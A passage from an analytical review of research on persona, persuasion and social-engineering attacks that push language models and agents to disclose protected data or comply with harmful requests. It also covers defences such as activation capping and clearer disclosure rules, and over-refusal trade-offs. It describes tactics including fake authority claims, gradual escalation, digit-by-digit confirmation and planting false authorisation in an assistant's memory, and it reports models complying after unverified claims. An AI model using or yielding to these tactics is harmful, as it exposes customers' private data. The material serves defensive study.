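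The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over its answers. They also averaged the activations from its ordinary answers with no role. They then subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the ordinary average to get a direction *v*, which they call the assistant axis. The position of any later answer on this axis is its projection ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, where *h* is the activation. A high value means the model is close to its default character.

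A separate analysis of how the roles differ gave nearly the same direction in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

The researchers pushed activations along the axis to test whether it affects behaviour. Pushing away from the assistant made models more likely to claim to be someone else, and Qwen invented a birthplace and a career. The researchers then ran 1,100 persona attacks, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same harmful questions with no persona. Pushing towards the assistant substantially reduced harmful answers, usually because the model still replied but gave harmless advice.

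Ordinary conversation also moves a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing help kept the models near the default. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them steadily away. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved them away, and these are similar to requests to play a character.

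The latest user message predicted a model's position fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but it predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A model can therefore return to its default range quickly. In one conversation, Qwen played an insider-trading broker and answered unethical questions. After several ordinary how-to questions, it was back in the default range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

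When the researchers gave Qwen a role and then asked a harmful question, the role's distance from the default assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (*r* between 0.39 and 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' results for heroes and villains.

Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activation with

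*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position they allow and *v* has length one. If τ is 5 and an answer sits at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the answer sits at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the answer back to 5. The model can still play a part, but its activations can't move as far from the default as they otherwise would.

With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to persona attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't protect reliably, since a model that complied with 80% of the attacks before capping would still comply with about 32%.

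The method also fails on some behaviour that accompanies movement along the axis. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on different descriptions of AI users, and all four shifted away from the assistant. Capping them with Lu and colleagues' settings left them just as ready to endorse the claims they had learned, so the shift was probably a side effect in this case.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) adds support for the idea that a persona attack works by activating a character within the model. In models fine-tuned to have an "evil" persona, successful persona attacks strongly activated the internal direction for that persona, while failed direct requests barely activated it. But the two groups differed both in whether the prompt used a persona and in whether it succeeded, so the comparison can't show which difference the activation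 is tied to.

Lu and colleagues did not study frontier models or models in a reasoning mode. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from 10 organisations and reports a related kind of drift in long coding sessions, although Lu and colleagues found that coding was one of the subjects that kept their models steady. The *ContextEcho* sessions were far longer, which may explain the difference. Some models drifted almost at once, one hardly drifted, and condensing the earlier part of the session did not reliably reset them. The drift mainly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, which is quite different from leaking a password.

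### Models playing people with secrets

In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (November 2026), Ebead, Formanek and Leibo combined role-play with private data for a different purpose. They wanted to simulate how people come to share information with scammers. One model-driven character held a social security number, a bank account number or a home address, and another tried to get it through a text conversation.

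The scenarios varied in whether the situation called for the information and whether the asker was the right person to receive it. In one, a billing office needs a student's bank account number to refund a cancelled guitar course. A classmate who has no part in the refund asks which account the student plans to use, and the student answers with the full number.

The table gives the number of conversations, out of 27, in which the holder shared the information. Only the last column describes appropriate sharing.

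| Model playing the characters | Not needed, asker has no relevant job | Not needed, asker has a relevant job elsewhere | Needed, wrong recipient | Needed, right recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 16 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, trusting holder | 14 | 24 | 17 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sceptical holder | 0 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
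| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 6 | 18 | 27 |

When the need was real but the recipient was wrong, holders with no added disposition leaked in 12 to 18 of the 27 conversations, depending on the model. Each model also played the asker, and a more persuasive asker would raise its own model's leak count, so these counts can't be used to rank how well the models keep secrets. The 27 conversations are nine scenarios run three times each, so they provide less information than 27 separate cases would.

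Comparing the trusting and sceptical holders is the closest thing here to a controlled test of how a character framing affects the disclosure of private data. The researchers changed only the holder's background, using two sentences about the holder's attitude that the software expanded into a memory. When the asker had an irrelevant job, the trusting background raised leaks from 2 to 24 out of 27. Some of this effect is unsurprising, because one of the sentences described a person who "prefers to be forthcoming with information when asked", which is close to an instruction to disclose. The trusting background made almost no difference when the asker's need was real, since most of those conversations leaked anyway. The sceptical background prevented a few leaks in those conversations, but also led holders to refuse the right recipient five times.

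How the holder made decisions also mattered. By default, the software prompted the holder to ask what a person like them would do in this situation. In another version, the holder listed its options and chose the one that best served its goal, and leaks to an irrelevant asker rose from 2 to 15 out of 27. One holder, a farmer, gave his tax number to an irrigation consultant because stopping to ask why might delay a grant. A game also gives the model a goal that disclosure would advance, so this result at least makes LayerX's account more plausible.

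Operators often write a personality into the system prompt, and "warm and forthcoming" is a natural description of a good support agent. The phone company should test its assistant with the exact personality it plans to use, because these results suggest that describing the assistant as friendly could weaken the rule beside that description.

### Whose failure is it?

When a model playing a gullible student gives away a bank account number, it isn't obvious that the model has failed. Ebead and colleagues asked it to portray a person, and people do fall for such requests, so a simulation in which nobody was ever scammed would be a bad one. A novelist can likewise write a foolish character without sharing that character's judgment. Every number in the scenarios was also synthetic and belonged to a character.

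One reply is that the assistant is a character too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training. If so, when the model plays the careless clerk, there may be no separate speaker behind the role still keeping the secret. Lu and colleagues' work gives this some support, since the default assistant is at one end of a range of characters and a prompt can move the model along it. Even so, training has clearly made the assistant special, because the models return to it when the conversation becomes ordinary.

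The phone company doesn't need to settle this, because giving a real customer's number to a stranger who isn't entitled to it is a leak, whichever character speaks the line. The student's invented account number isn't a leak in that sense, but it could still be a warning if models that leak in a simulation also leak as assistants. Ebead and colleagues did not test the same models guarding the same records in their ordinary role.

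Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to role-play. In the published examples, it called the setup a social engineering attack and refused to write any dialogue, even when a university worker in the scene needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. The researchers reported these refusals separately because declining to act in a scene differs from playing someone who keeps a secret.

It was right to score withholding and rightful disclosure separately, because a combined score can favor a model that refuses everything. Such a model would withhold correctly in all 81 cases that called for it and fail the other 27, for a combined score of 75%. Llama 4 Maverick, which gave the information to every rightful recipient, scored 70%. *CredLeakBench* found the same trade-off between withholding data and completing legitimate requests in agents working on their own. With cautiously worded instructions, five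 commercial models leaked credentials in at most 3.1% of runs but completed no more than 4.2% of the legitimate tasks.

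## Authority, urgency and gradual pressure

When the stranger uses persuasion instead of role-play or a claim that the data is fake, they accept that the customer is real and that the assistant has a rule to follow. They then offer reasons or social cues to hand over the number anyway.

The stranger can claim authority by posing as a supervisor or saying the security team has approved the request. They can create urgency by saying the customer's child is ill and the school has to call within minutes. To build commitment, they start with a small request, such as which plan the customer is on, and work up to the customer's phone number. They can also use what psychologists call social proof, by claiming that other support agents always read the number out. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, lists authority, urgency and social proof among the reasons an attacker can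 offer. It attributes their effect to human-written training text, which makes models susceptible to social pressure, and to later training that rewards cooperation.

Unlike the other forms of pressure, authority can be a good reason to disclose the number. A real supervisor may be entitled to it, but a deadline or the habits of other agents don't entitle anyone to it. A model that believes a fake supervisor may therefore have applied its rule correctly to false information, as with the dummy account, whereas a model that gives in to urgency has misapplied its rule.

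### From 40 techniques to matched controls

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, grouped into 13 strategies. The techniques range from logical argument and expert endorsement to flattery, time pressure and threats. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite plain harmful requests using these techniques, then tried the rewritten requests on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

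The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on each model, counting only responses to which GPT-4, the judge, gave its top score for harmfulness. But each request had ten trials, and if these were independent, a success rate of about 22% per trial would be enough to reach 92%. A rewritten request also differs from the plain one in length, tone and detail, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from persuasion.

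In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), a team led from the Wharton business school, held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. They tested seven principles of influence set out by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team, and paired every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. In the authority prompt, the user claimed that a famous AI developer had said the model would help. In its control, the assurance came from someone who knew nothing about AI. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

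The expanded study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), appeared in PNAS in May 2026. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reasoned before answering. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. The study tested seven persuasion principles with two versions of each prompt, and ran 500 conversations for each combination, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

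| Principle | Insults, GPT-4o mini (2025): control | Insults: persuasive | Drug synthesis, three models (2026): control | Drug synthesis: persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (an expert asks or vouches) | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (an easier request comes first) | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour comes first) | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
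| Scarcity (time is short) | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (family or shared identity) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

All 21 pairings of a model with a principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This is good evidence that social cues affect current models. The table doesn't reliably rank the principles, though, because the effects depended heavily on each prompt's wording.

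The authority and unity prompts also resemble support-desk conversations less than their names suggest. The published examples from 2026 cast the model as a chemistry student who is asked a question by Marie Curie in the authority version and by the student's sister in the unity version. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid rose from 6% for an unknown woman to 66% for the sister. The control used the same scene, so the comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of changing a character in a fiction, whereas a caller who claims to be a supervisor is making a claim about the real world.

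Crude appeals seem to be losing their effect. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, 2026) that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic. To create time pressure, they had to place a countdown to a reboot among dull technical details. The 16-point increase therefore reflects prompts the researchers had adapted to these models. An attacker would adapt too, but an ordinary caller in a hurry might have much less effect.

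### Why a compliance rate is not a leak rate

The experiment contained no customer record, no operator's rule and no one entitled to an answer, so the 51.3% is not the chance that a persuasive stranger gets a customer's number. The researchers also chose substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied in a pilot. That was sensible, since persuasion can't raise a rate that is already 100%, but it means that the 35.3% baseline is partly a product of the selection. According to Dolan, both rates also include partial compliance, such as a reply that gave some chemical steps but left out temperatures or exact measurements.

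The increase doesn't transfer easily either. Suppose the phone company's assistant leaks in 0.1% of direct requests. Adding 16 percentage points would give a leak rate of about 16%. But persuasion in the Wharton experiment also multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9, and applying that to 0.1% gives only about 0.2%. Nothing in the data favours one calculation over the other for a support assistant, and the answers differ by a factor of about 80. (Knowledge at Wharton writes that persuasion more than doubled the odds, which slightly overstates the published figures.)

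In the Singapore challenge, social and cultural appeals extracted hidden values in about 38% of English attempts, but that category mixed claims of authority with politeness and formality.

### Claims of permission

A simple claim of authority can be enough to make a model comply. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most of the time, the user asserted something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or trickery in the prompts. Attackers also often succeeded by claiming to own the target equipment, or by describing the job as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws.

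One man used a model to run a mass mailing to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for his site and called the plan close to phishing. After he replied that they were his former users, the model reversed its assessment without verifying the claim, then made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. Another attacker wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's persistent memory, so every later session began with it in the context. Operators of assistants with memory have to consider that a false claim accepted once may return in later conversations.

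In several logs, models demanded a link to the bug bounty programme or a written agreement before testing a company's systems, though sometimes the user only had to repeat that it was a bug bounty. Talos gives no success rates, and its sample leans towards attackers who got enough help to keep going. These users also wanted malware, spam and break-ins, so the logs record misuse by the model's own user and are of little use for estimating how often an assistant leaks a record. As in the phone company's case, the users made the kind of claim that the model could not check.

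Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measurement of how an authority claim affects the disclosure of personal data in *VisualLeakBench*. They gave four models pictures of sticky notes containing invented personal details and asked what the notes said. In one version, the user said they couldn't read their own handwriting. In another, the user claimed to own the data and need it for compliance. In the last, the user said they had a visual impairment. Each figure is the share of 96 images for which the model gave the detail in full.

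| Model (2025) | Own handwriting | Data owner, compliance | Visual impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.5% | 53.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.2% | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

Compared with the handwriting story, the authority claim raised disclosure in two models, more than halved it in one and left it unchanged in one. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed less than GPT-5.2 under the authority claim but far more under the handwriting story, so a buyer who ran only one of these tests would have preferred a different model depending on the test.

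The experiment is mainly useful as evidence that the same claim can push different models in opposite directions. Its results aren't leak rates for a business assistant. All three versions include a story, so there is no direct request to compare them with, and someone who uploads a picture of a note often does own it, in which case reading it aloud is the right answer.

### Pressure on a model that holds the data

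*PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested something closer to a support conversation. In each of 1,000 invented dialogues, the user's first message mentioned a phone number, email address, social security number or credit card number. After zero to six turns on other subjects, the user asked for the detail back. The study ran each dialogue with three versions of that final message: a plain question, a question with a justification such as filling in a form, and an urgent, high-pressure demand.

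| Model (2025) | Disclosed under at least one version, per dialogue | Plain question | With a justification | Urgent demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 28.1% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.7% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54.6% | 38.7% | 33.3% | 40.6% |

Urgency cut GPT-OSS's disclosure rate from 39.3% to 32.9%, perhaps because the model treated pressure as a warning sign. It raised Qwen's rate by only 1.9 percentage points over the plain question. Giving a justification made DeepSeek and Qwen less likely to disclose. Although the differences between the versions of the question are statistically significant, Maldonado Romero classifies the effect of pressure as negligible in all three models.

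The type of data mattered far more. GPT-OSS returned phone numbers in 70.9% of attempts and email addresses in 78.2%, but social security numbers in only 0.14% and credit card numbers in none. The other two models showed the same pattern less sharply. The models seem to have learned to treat certain formats as sensitive, but not phone numbers, so a phone company gets little protection from this.

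Whether these disclosures are leaks is debatable. Maldonado Romero has in mind a shared session, where a second person uses the same assistant, or an outside instruction that enters the conversation later. But if the dialogue contains no sign that the speaker has changed and no rule against repeating the detail, a model that returns a user's own phone number on request has made no error. The 38.7% to 54.6% range shows how often these models repeat what is in their context, and it would be a leak rate only if the person asking was not entitled to the answer.

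*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had access to a simulated user's payments, contacts, passwords and other apps. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, sending the agent messages while posing as someone the user might trust. It combined claimed authority, urgency and emotional appeals with requests that gradually grew, such as asking for $50 for parking before a $3,000 deposit for surgery. It changed tactics when the agent refused.

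On the 160 Chinese tasks, the attack's success rate ranged from 16.9% of conversations for GPT-6 to 84.3% for the small Qwen3-8B. On the English tasks, which did not include GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. So attacks that use sustained social pressure still work on models released in 2026 when those models can act on the attacker's requests. But the headline rates combine two kinds of success, unauthorised payments and disclosures of sensitive information. There was also no version in which the attacker asked plainly, so the rates can't be attributed to the pressure.

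He and colleagues also ran the attack with added blunt commands telling the agent to ignore its safety rules. These commands raised the success rate against GPT-6 from 16.9% to 42.5% but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%.

Agents rarely checked the attacker's story, even though they had tools for looking up the facts or calling a relative. No model verified more than 32% of the points it could have checked. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most and still fell for 75% of the attacks, perhaps partly because accomplices had taken over the channels for checking in the hardest quarter of the tasks and confirmed the lie. Agents can also fall for a deceptive page without any conversation. In *CredLeakBench*, GPT-5 mini did so in 14.1% of the phishing runs when working on its own.

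### Asking for less after a refusal

People who have just refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one, an effect psychologists call door-in-the-face. In the original 1975 field experiment, agreement rose from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether this works on nine commercial models.

The small request asked for an opinion, such as which organisation of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. The large one asked the model to rank every such organisation, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan ran each of 60 such pairs ten times per condition. In one condition, the small request came first. In another, it followed a harmless factual question on the same subject, which the model had answered. In the main condition, it followed the large request,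 which the models had nearly always declined.

| Model | Small request alone | After an answered harmless question | After the large request | Change from small request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
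| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique raised compliance on Anthropic's larger models but lowered it on its smallest and on the strongest OpenAI and Google models in the test. To test whether any earlier refusal would have the same effect, Jordan also opened with a large request on an unrelated subject. This produced less compliance than the related request on all nine models, so the retreat itself added some compliance on every model. The unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but significantly lowered it on five other models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. The models therefore differed mainly in how a refusal affected their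 response to the next request.

Jordan then tried the technique on requests that six of the models had refused in ten public benchmarks. No model complied significantly more often, and Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinions, lost 13.3. The main difference was that most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the opinions had no use beyond being read.

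Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with the refusal they have just written. A model that declined because no objective ranking exists can offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but one that declined to write harmful instructions would contradict itself by writing a shorter version. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess about the cause because the experiment measured only behaviour.

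Jordan also tested the effect of asking for less without any persuasion. The test took 265 refused requests for usable content and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four retries, with no flattery, pressure or earlier refusal in the conversation. The change in what was requested was therefore enough to get an answer. If an attack study lets the attacker ask for less as the conversation goes on, it can report a success for persuasion when the attacker only obtained something harmless.

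A request for a protected value counts as a usable request. If the assistant has just said it can't share a customer's contact details, that refusal also covers the last four digits of the phone number, so Jordan's explanation predicts that then asking for only those digits would fail. Nobody has published a test of this prediction. The phone company should run one, because a request for part of a number is not harmless in the way a request for an explanation is.

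Asking an assistant to confirm a value is a particularly risky kind of smaller request. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, requests to confirm a value led to disclosure in 25.9% of turns, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. Confirmation can also give away a number that the assistant never writes. If the assistant will say whether a guess at the next digit is right, a stranger can find the last seven digits in at most 63 questions, instead of up to ten million guesses at all seven together. A rule against "sharing" a number should therefore also forbid confirming any part of it.

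### Small steps and repeated requests

Gradual pressure can mean getting a series of small agreements or repeating the same request until the model gives in. The evidence is stronger for small agreements. In the 2026 Wharton experiment, commitment produced the largest increase in compliance, from 47% to 83%. In the commitment version, the model had already explained how to make a related substance, but the control had no earlier exchange. The extra turn alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because in Jordan's experiment an earlier exchange about a harmless fact lowered compliance on every model. The two experiments used different requests, but together they suggest that the content of the first step matters.

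Jordan also notes that the Wharton conversations used a scripted first answer. A real attacker has to get that answer from the model, and may fail. At the phone company, asking about shop hours first would probably gain the stranger little, but getting the customer's plan or billing date might make the phone number easier to extract. The company can test this by planting a mildly sensitive item and a protected item in the record, then asking for the protected one with and without the other already disclosed.

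Repetition alone seems less effective than people might expect. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, increasingly insistent requests got nothing, and the eight models refused even a blunt order to disregard their instructions. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, about 62% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. *Loose Lips* (2026), which also studied conversations between agents, found that the leak rate per turn peaked in the first turn or two and then fell for almost every model. Longer conversations could still leak more in total. One small reasoning model's leak rate rose from about 1.6% with one turn to about 4.9% with six.

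Some models refuse several times and then disclose. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent asked another for a secret, against the operator's rule, for up to 20 rounds. Qwen3-32B leaked in 66 of 152 of these episodes and in none of the 78 where nobody asked, so the requests caused the leaks. In one episode, the agent refused four times, then posted the secret when the other agent described the request as a routine handover.

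Declining resistance could explain these totals, but so could a constant risk in each round. If every round had the same 2.8% chance of a leak, about 43% of 20-round episodes would end in one, which matches the 66 out of 152. Raghav notes that leaks tended to come in early rounds, which counts against a steady build-up. Either explanation gives operators a reason to limit how many times someone can ask. To find out which is right, a tester would have to compare the 15th request in a long conversation with the same request in a new one.

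### When other agents disclose

An agent can also face social pressure when no one asks it for anything. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) describes a simulated discussion site modelled on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The site had 2,533 agents running on three versions of GPT-5, each holding an invented private profile of its human user. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies.

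About 1.8% of the agents' contributions revealed something private. Priyanshu and colleagues describe the leakage as socially contagious. Replies revealed private details 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had done so, eight times the 1.6% rate when it hadn't. The paper's introduction gives the increase as 5.1 times, which doesn't match its results.

The comparison can't establish that one disclosure caused the next. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in technical forums to more than 16% in the introductions forum. A reply that follows a disclosure is more likely to be in a thread where everyone is talking about themselves, so some of the eightfold difference would appear even if the agents ignored each other. Comparing replies within the same forum, or ideally in the same thread with and without the earlier disclosure, would separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the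 topic.

The researchers also ran single agents on frozen copies of the site, most of them with planted posts in which fictitious agents casually shared personal details. Telling GPT-5 not to reveal private information cut its leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but the same instruction cut GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. A model judged what counted as private, and the researchers regard their totals as an upper bound. The setting also encouraged disclosure more than most, since agents on a social site are there to talk. A support assistant has less occasion to volunteer information, but its context may still contain earlier disclosures, such as a colleague's note that quotes a customer's number in full. The phone company could test for the same effect by running identical unauthorised requests with and without such a note about a different customer.

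## Strengthening the model's own refusal

To strengthen refusals, an operator can start by rewriting the rule in the system prompt, which takes little effort and works immediately. The other options involve training the model further. Developers do most of this training, though a company running an open model can do some too. All of these measures still rely on the model to refuse, so they can lower the leak rate but can't guarantee that it reaches zero.

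### Clearer disclosure rules

Many reframed requests work because the rule doesn't make clear whether it covers them. If the phone company's rule only protects "customer data", the model has to decide whether a dummy account counts. A clearer rule would let the assistant give out a number only when the software has marked the user as verified. It would also specify that nothing the user types can change that status, and that the rule covers partial numbers, encoded numbers and supposed test data.

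Models can still break a clear rule. In a 2025 test of stated access rights, Fazlija and colleagues gave models a very simple rule, and the models refused only 10% to 65% of unauthorised requests. The researchers also sent requests that falsely claimed an employee's identity in a format copied from the system prompt. The best model handled 51% of these correctly and the worst 4%.

*Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, a follow-up by Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), tested small models, mostly from 2025, on 10,500 questions of the same kind. The table shows how often some of them, including the fine-tuned versions discussed below, gave the correct response.

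| Model | Unauthorised requests | False identity claims | Authorised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | 1.9% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 39.6% | 22.3% | 80.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 30.7% | 0.4% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 29.4% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.0% | 6.7% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 50.1% | 15.3% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 0.9% | 96.0% |
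| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 56.7% | 33.9% | 97.3% |

GPT-5 nano refused about half of the plain unauthorised requests but almost none of those that used lies. As in the 2025 test, some failures were formatting errors or invented data instead of leaks. The larger models of 2026 would probably do better, but neither study tested them.

### CredLeakBench and the cost of over-refusal

*CredLeakBench*, from October 2026, measured the benefits and drawbacks of giving extra instructions to an agent that holds someone's passwords and personal records. The user is honest, and the danger comes from phishing pages that imitate 15 fictional services. The agent has to judge whether a page is entitled to the data, just as the phone company's assistant has to judge whether a caller is.

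Each phishing case has a legitimate counterpart. In the directed setting, the user supplies a link and asks the agent to log in. In the autonomous setting, the user only asks it to sort an inbox, which contains either a phishing email or a genuine one. The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submits any of the user's data to an unauthorised page. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate runs in which it submits no form. Each figure below averages results over three runs and four wordings of the user's request.

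| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
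| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked less in the autonomous setting than in the directed setting, but also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. In the autonomous setting, it handled 98.2% of the phishing cases and 11.7% of the legitimate ones correctly, an average of 55%. An agent that never logged in anywhere would average 50%. Opus averaged 81% in the directed setting, so it distinguished phishing from legitimate pages much better there, even though it leaked more.

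The false-refusal rate somewhat penalizes careful agents, because it counts asking the user before logging in as a refusal. A third setting shows how much this can matter. The agent received a phishing email about a real task, such as a bill, and could reach the genuine site through an address in its records. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of safe logins to the genuine site, at 27.7% of 672 cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked or logged in, but it referred 722 of the full set of 768 cases to the user, which someone who has given an agent all their passwords might prefer.

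The wording of the user's request had a large effect. Asking GPT-5 mini to check the link first, instead of making a neutral request, cut its directed leak rate from 59.9% to 9.4% but raised its false refusals from zero to 46.9%. The same change cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate from 56.2% to 18.8%, with no false refusals under either wording. Urgent requests lowered directed leaks in six of the seven models. In the autonomous setting, where the phishing email was also urgent, Opus and Luna leaked more than they did with neutral wording.

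The benchmark also varied the instructions in the system prompt. One version gave general advice to act safely, and another told the agent to compare the page's domain with the service's official one before entering a password. Each cell shows the leak rate and then the false-refusal rate in the directed setting.

| Model | No added instruction | General safety advice | Instruction to check the domain |
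|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% / 25.5% | 23.4% / 24.0% | 12.5% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% / 18.8% | 53.6% / 7.8% | 12.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% / 0.0% | 59.4% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% / 25.0% | 70.3% / 21.9% | 22.4% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% / 14.1% | 75.5% / 14.1% | 20.3% / 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 3.1% | 85.9% / 3.1% | 54.7% / 0.0% |
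| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% / 5.2% | 88.5% / 6.8% | 71.9% / 15.6% |

General advice did little to reduce leaks, and two models leaked more with it. The specific instruction reduced leaks in all seven models and false refusals in five, so more caution doesn't always make a model less useful. However, agents given this instruction also received the list of official domains, which may have helped as much as the wording. A tool that checked the address for the agent reduced leaks about as much or slightly more.

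The remaining leaks show how a specific rule can fail. One phishing case in eight used the right domain over an unencrypted connection, which the benchmark counts as unauthorised. An agent that compared only the domain names, as the instruction told it to, would have found a match. Across all the instructions, every model leaked in more than 80% of these unencrypted cases in the directed setting. Opus and Sonnet leaked in about one case in eight when told to compare domain names, so this gap may explain nearly all their remaining leaks.

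In the autonomous setting, the same kind of rule affected models very differently. A policy of releasing data only to official domains cut Luna's leaks from 43.8% to 12.5% and its false refusals from 87.5% to 40.6%. It cut Gemini's leaks from 16.7% to 6.2% but raised its false refusals from 31.2% to 87.5%. An operator therefore has to test a new rule on the model it will use, with legitimate requests as well as attacks.

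The phone company's software can write the user's verified status into the system prompt, next to the rule. The model can then check that status instead of judging how honest the user's story sounds.

### Training on reframed requests

Developers can also train a model on reframed requests paired with the right answers. In the past-tense study, this removed the weakness from GPT-3.5 Turbo but increased over-refusal. A good training set therefore also needs legitimate requests in the same framings. For the phone company, a pair of examples could show a verified customer and a stranger telling the same long story and asking for the same number, with the model giving it only to the customer.

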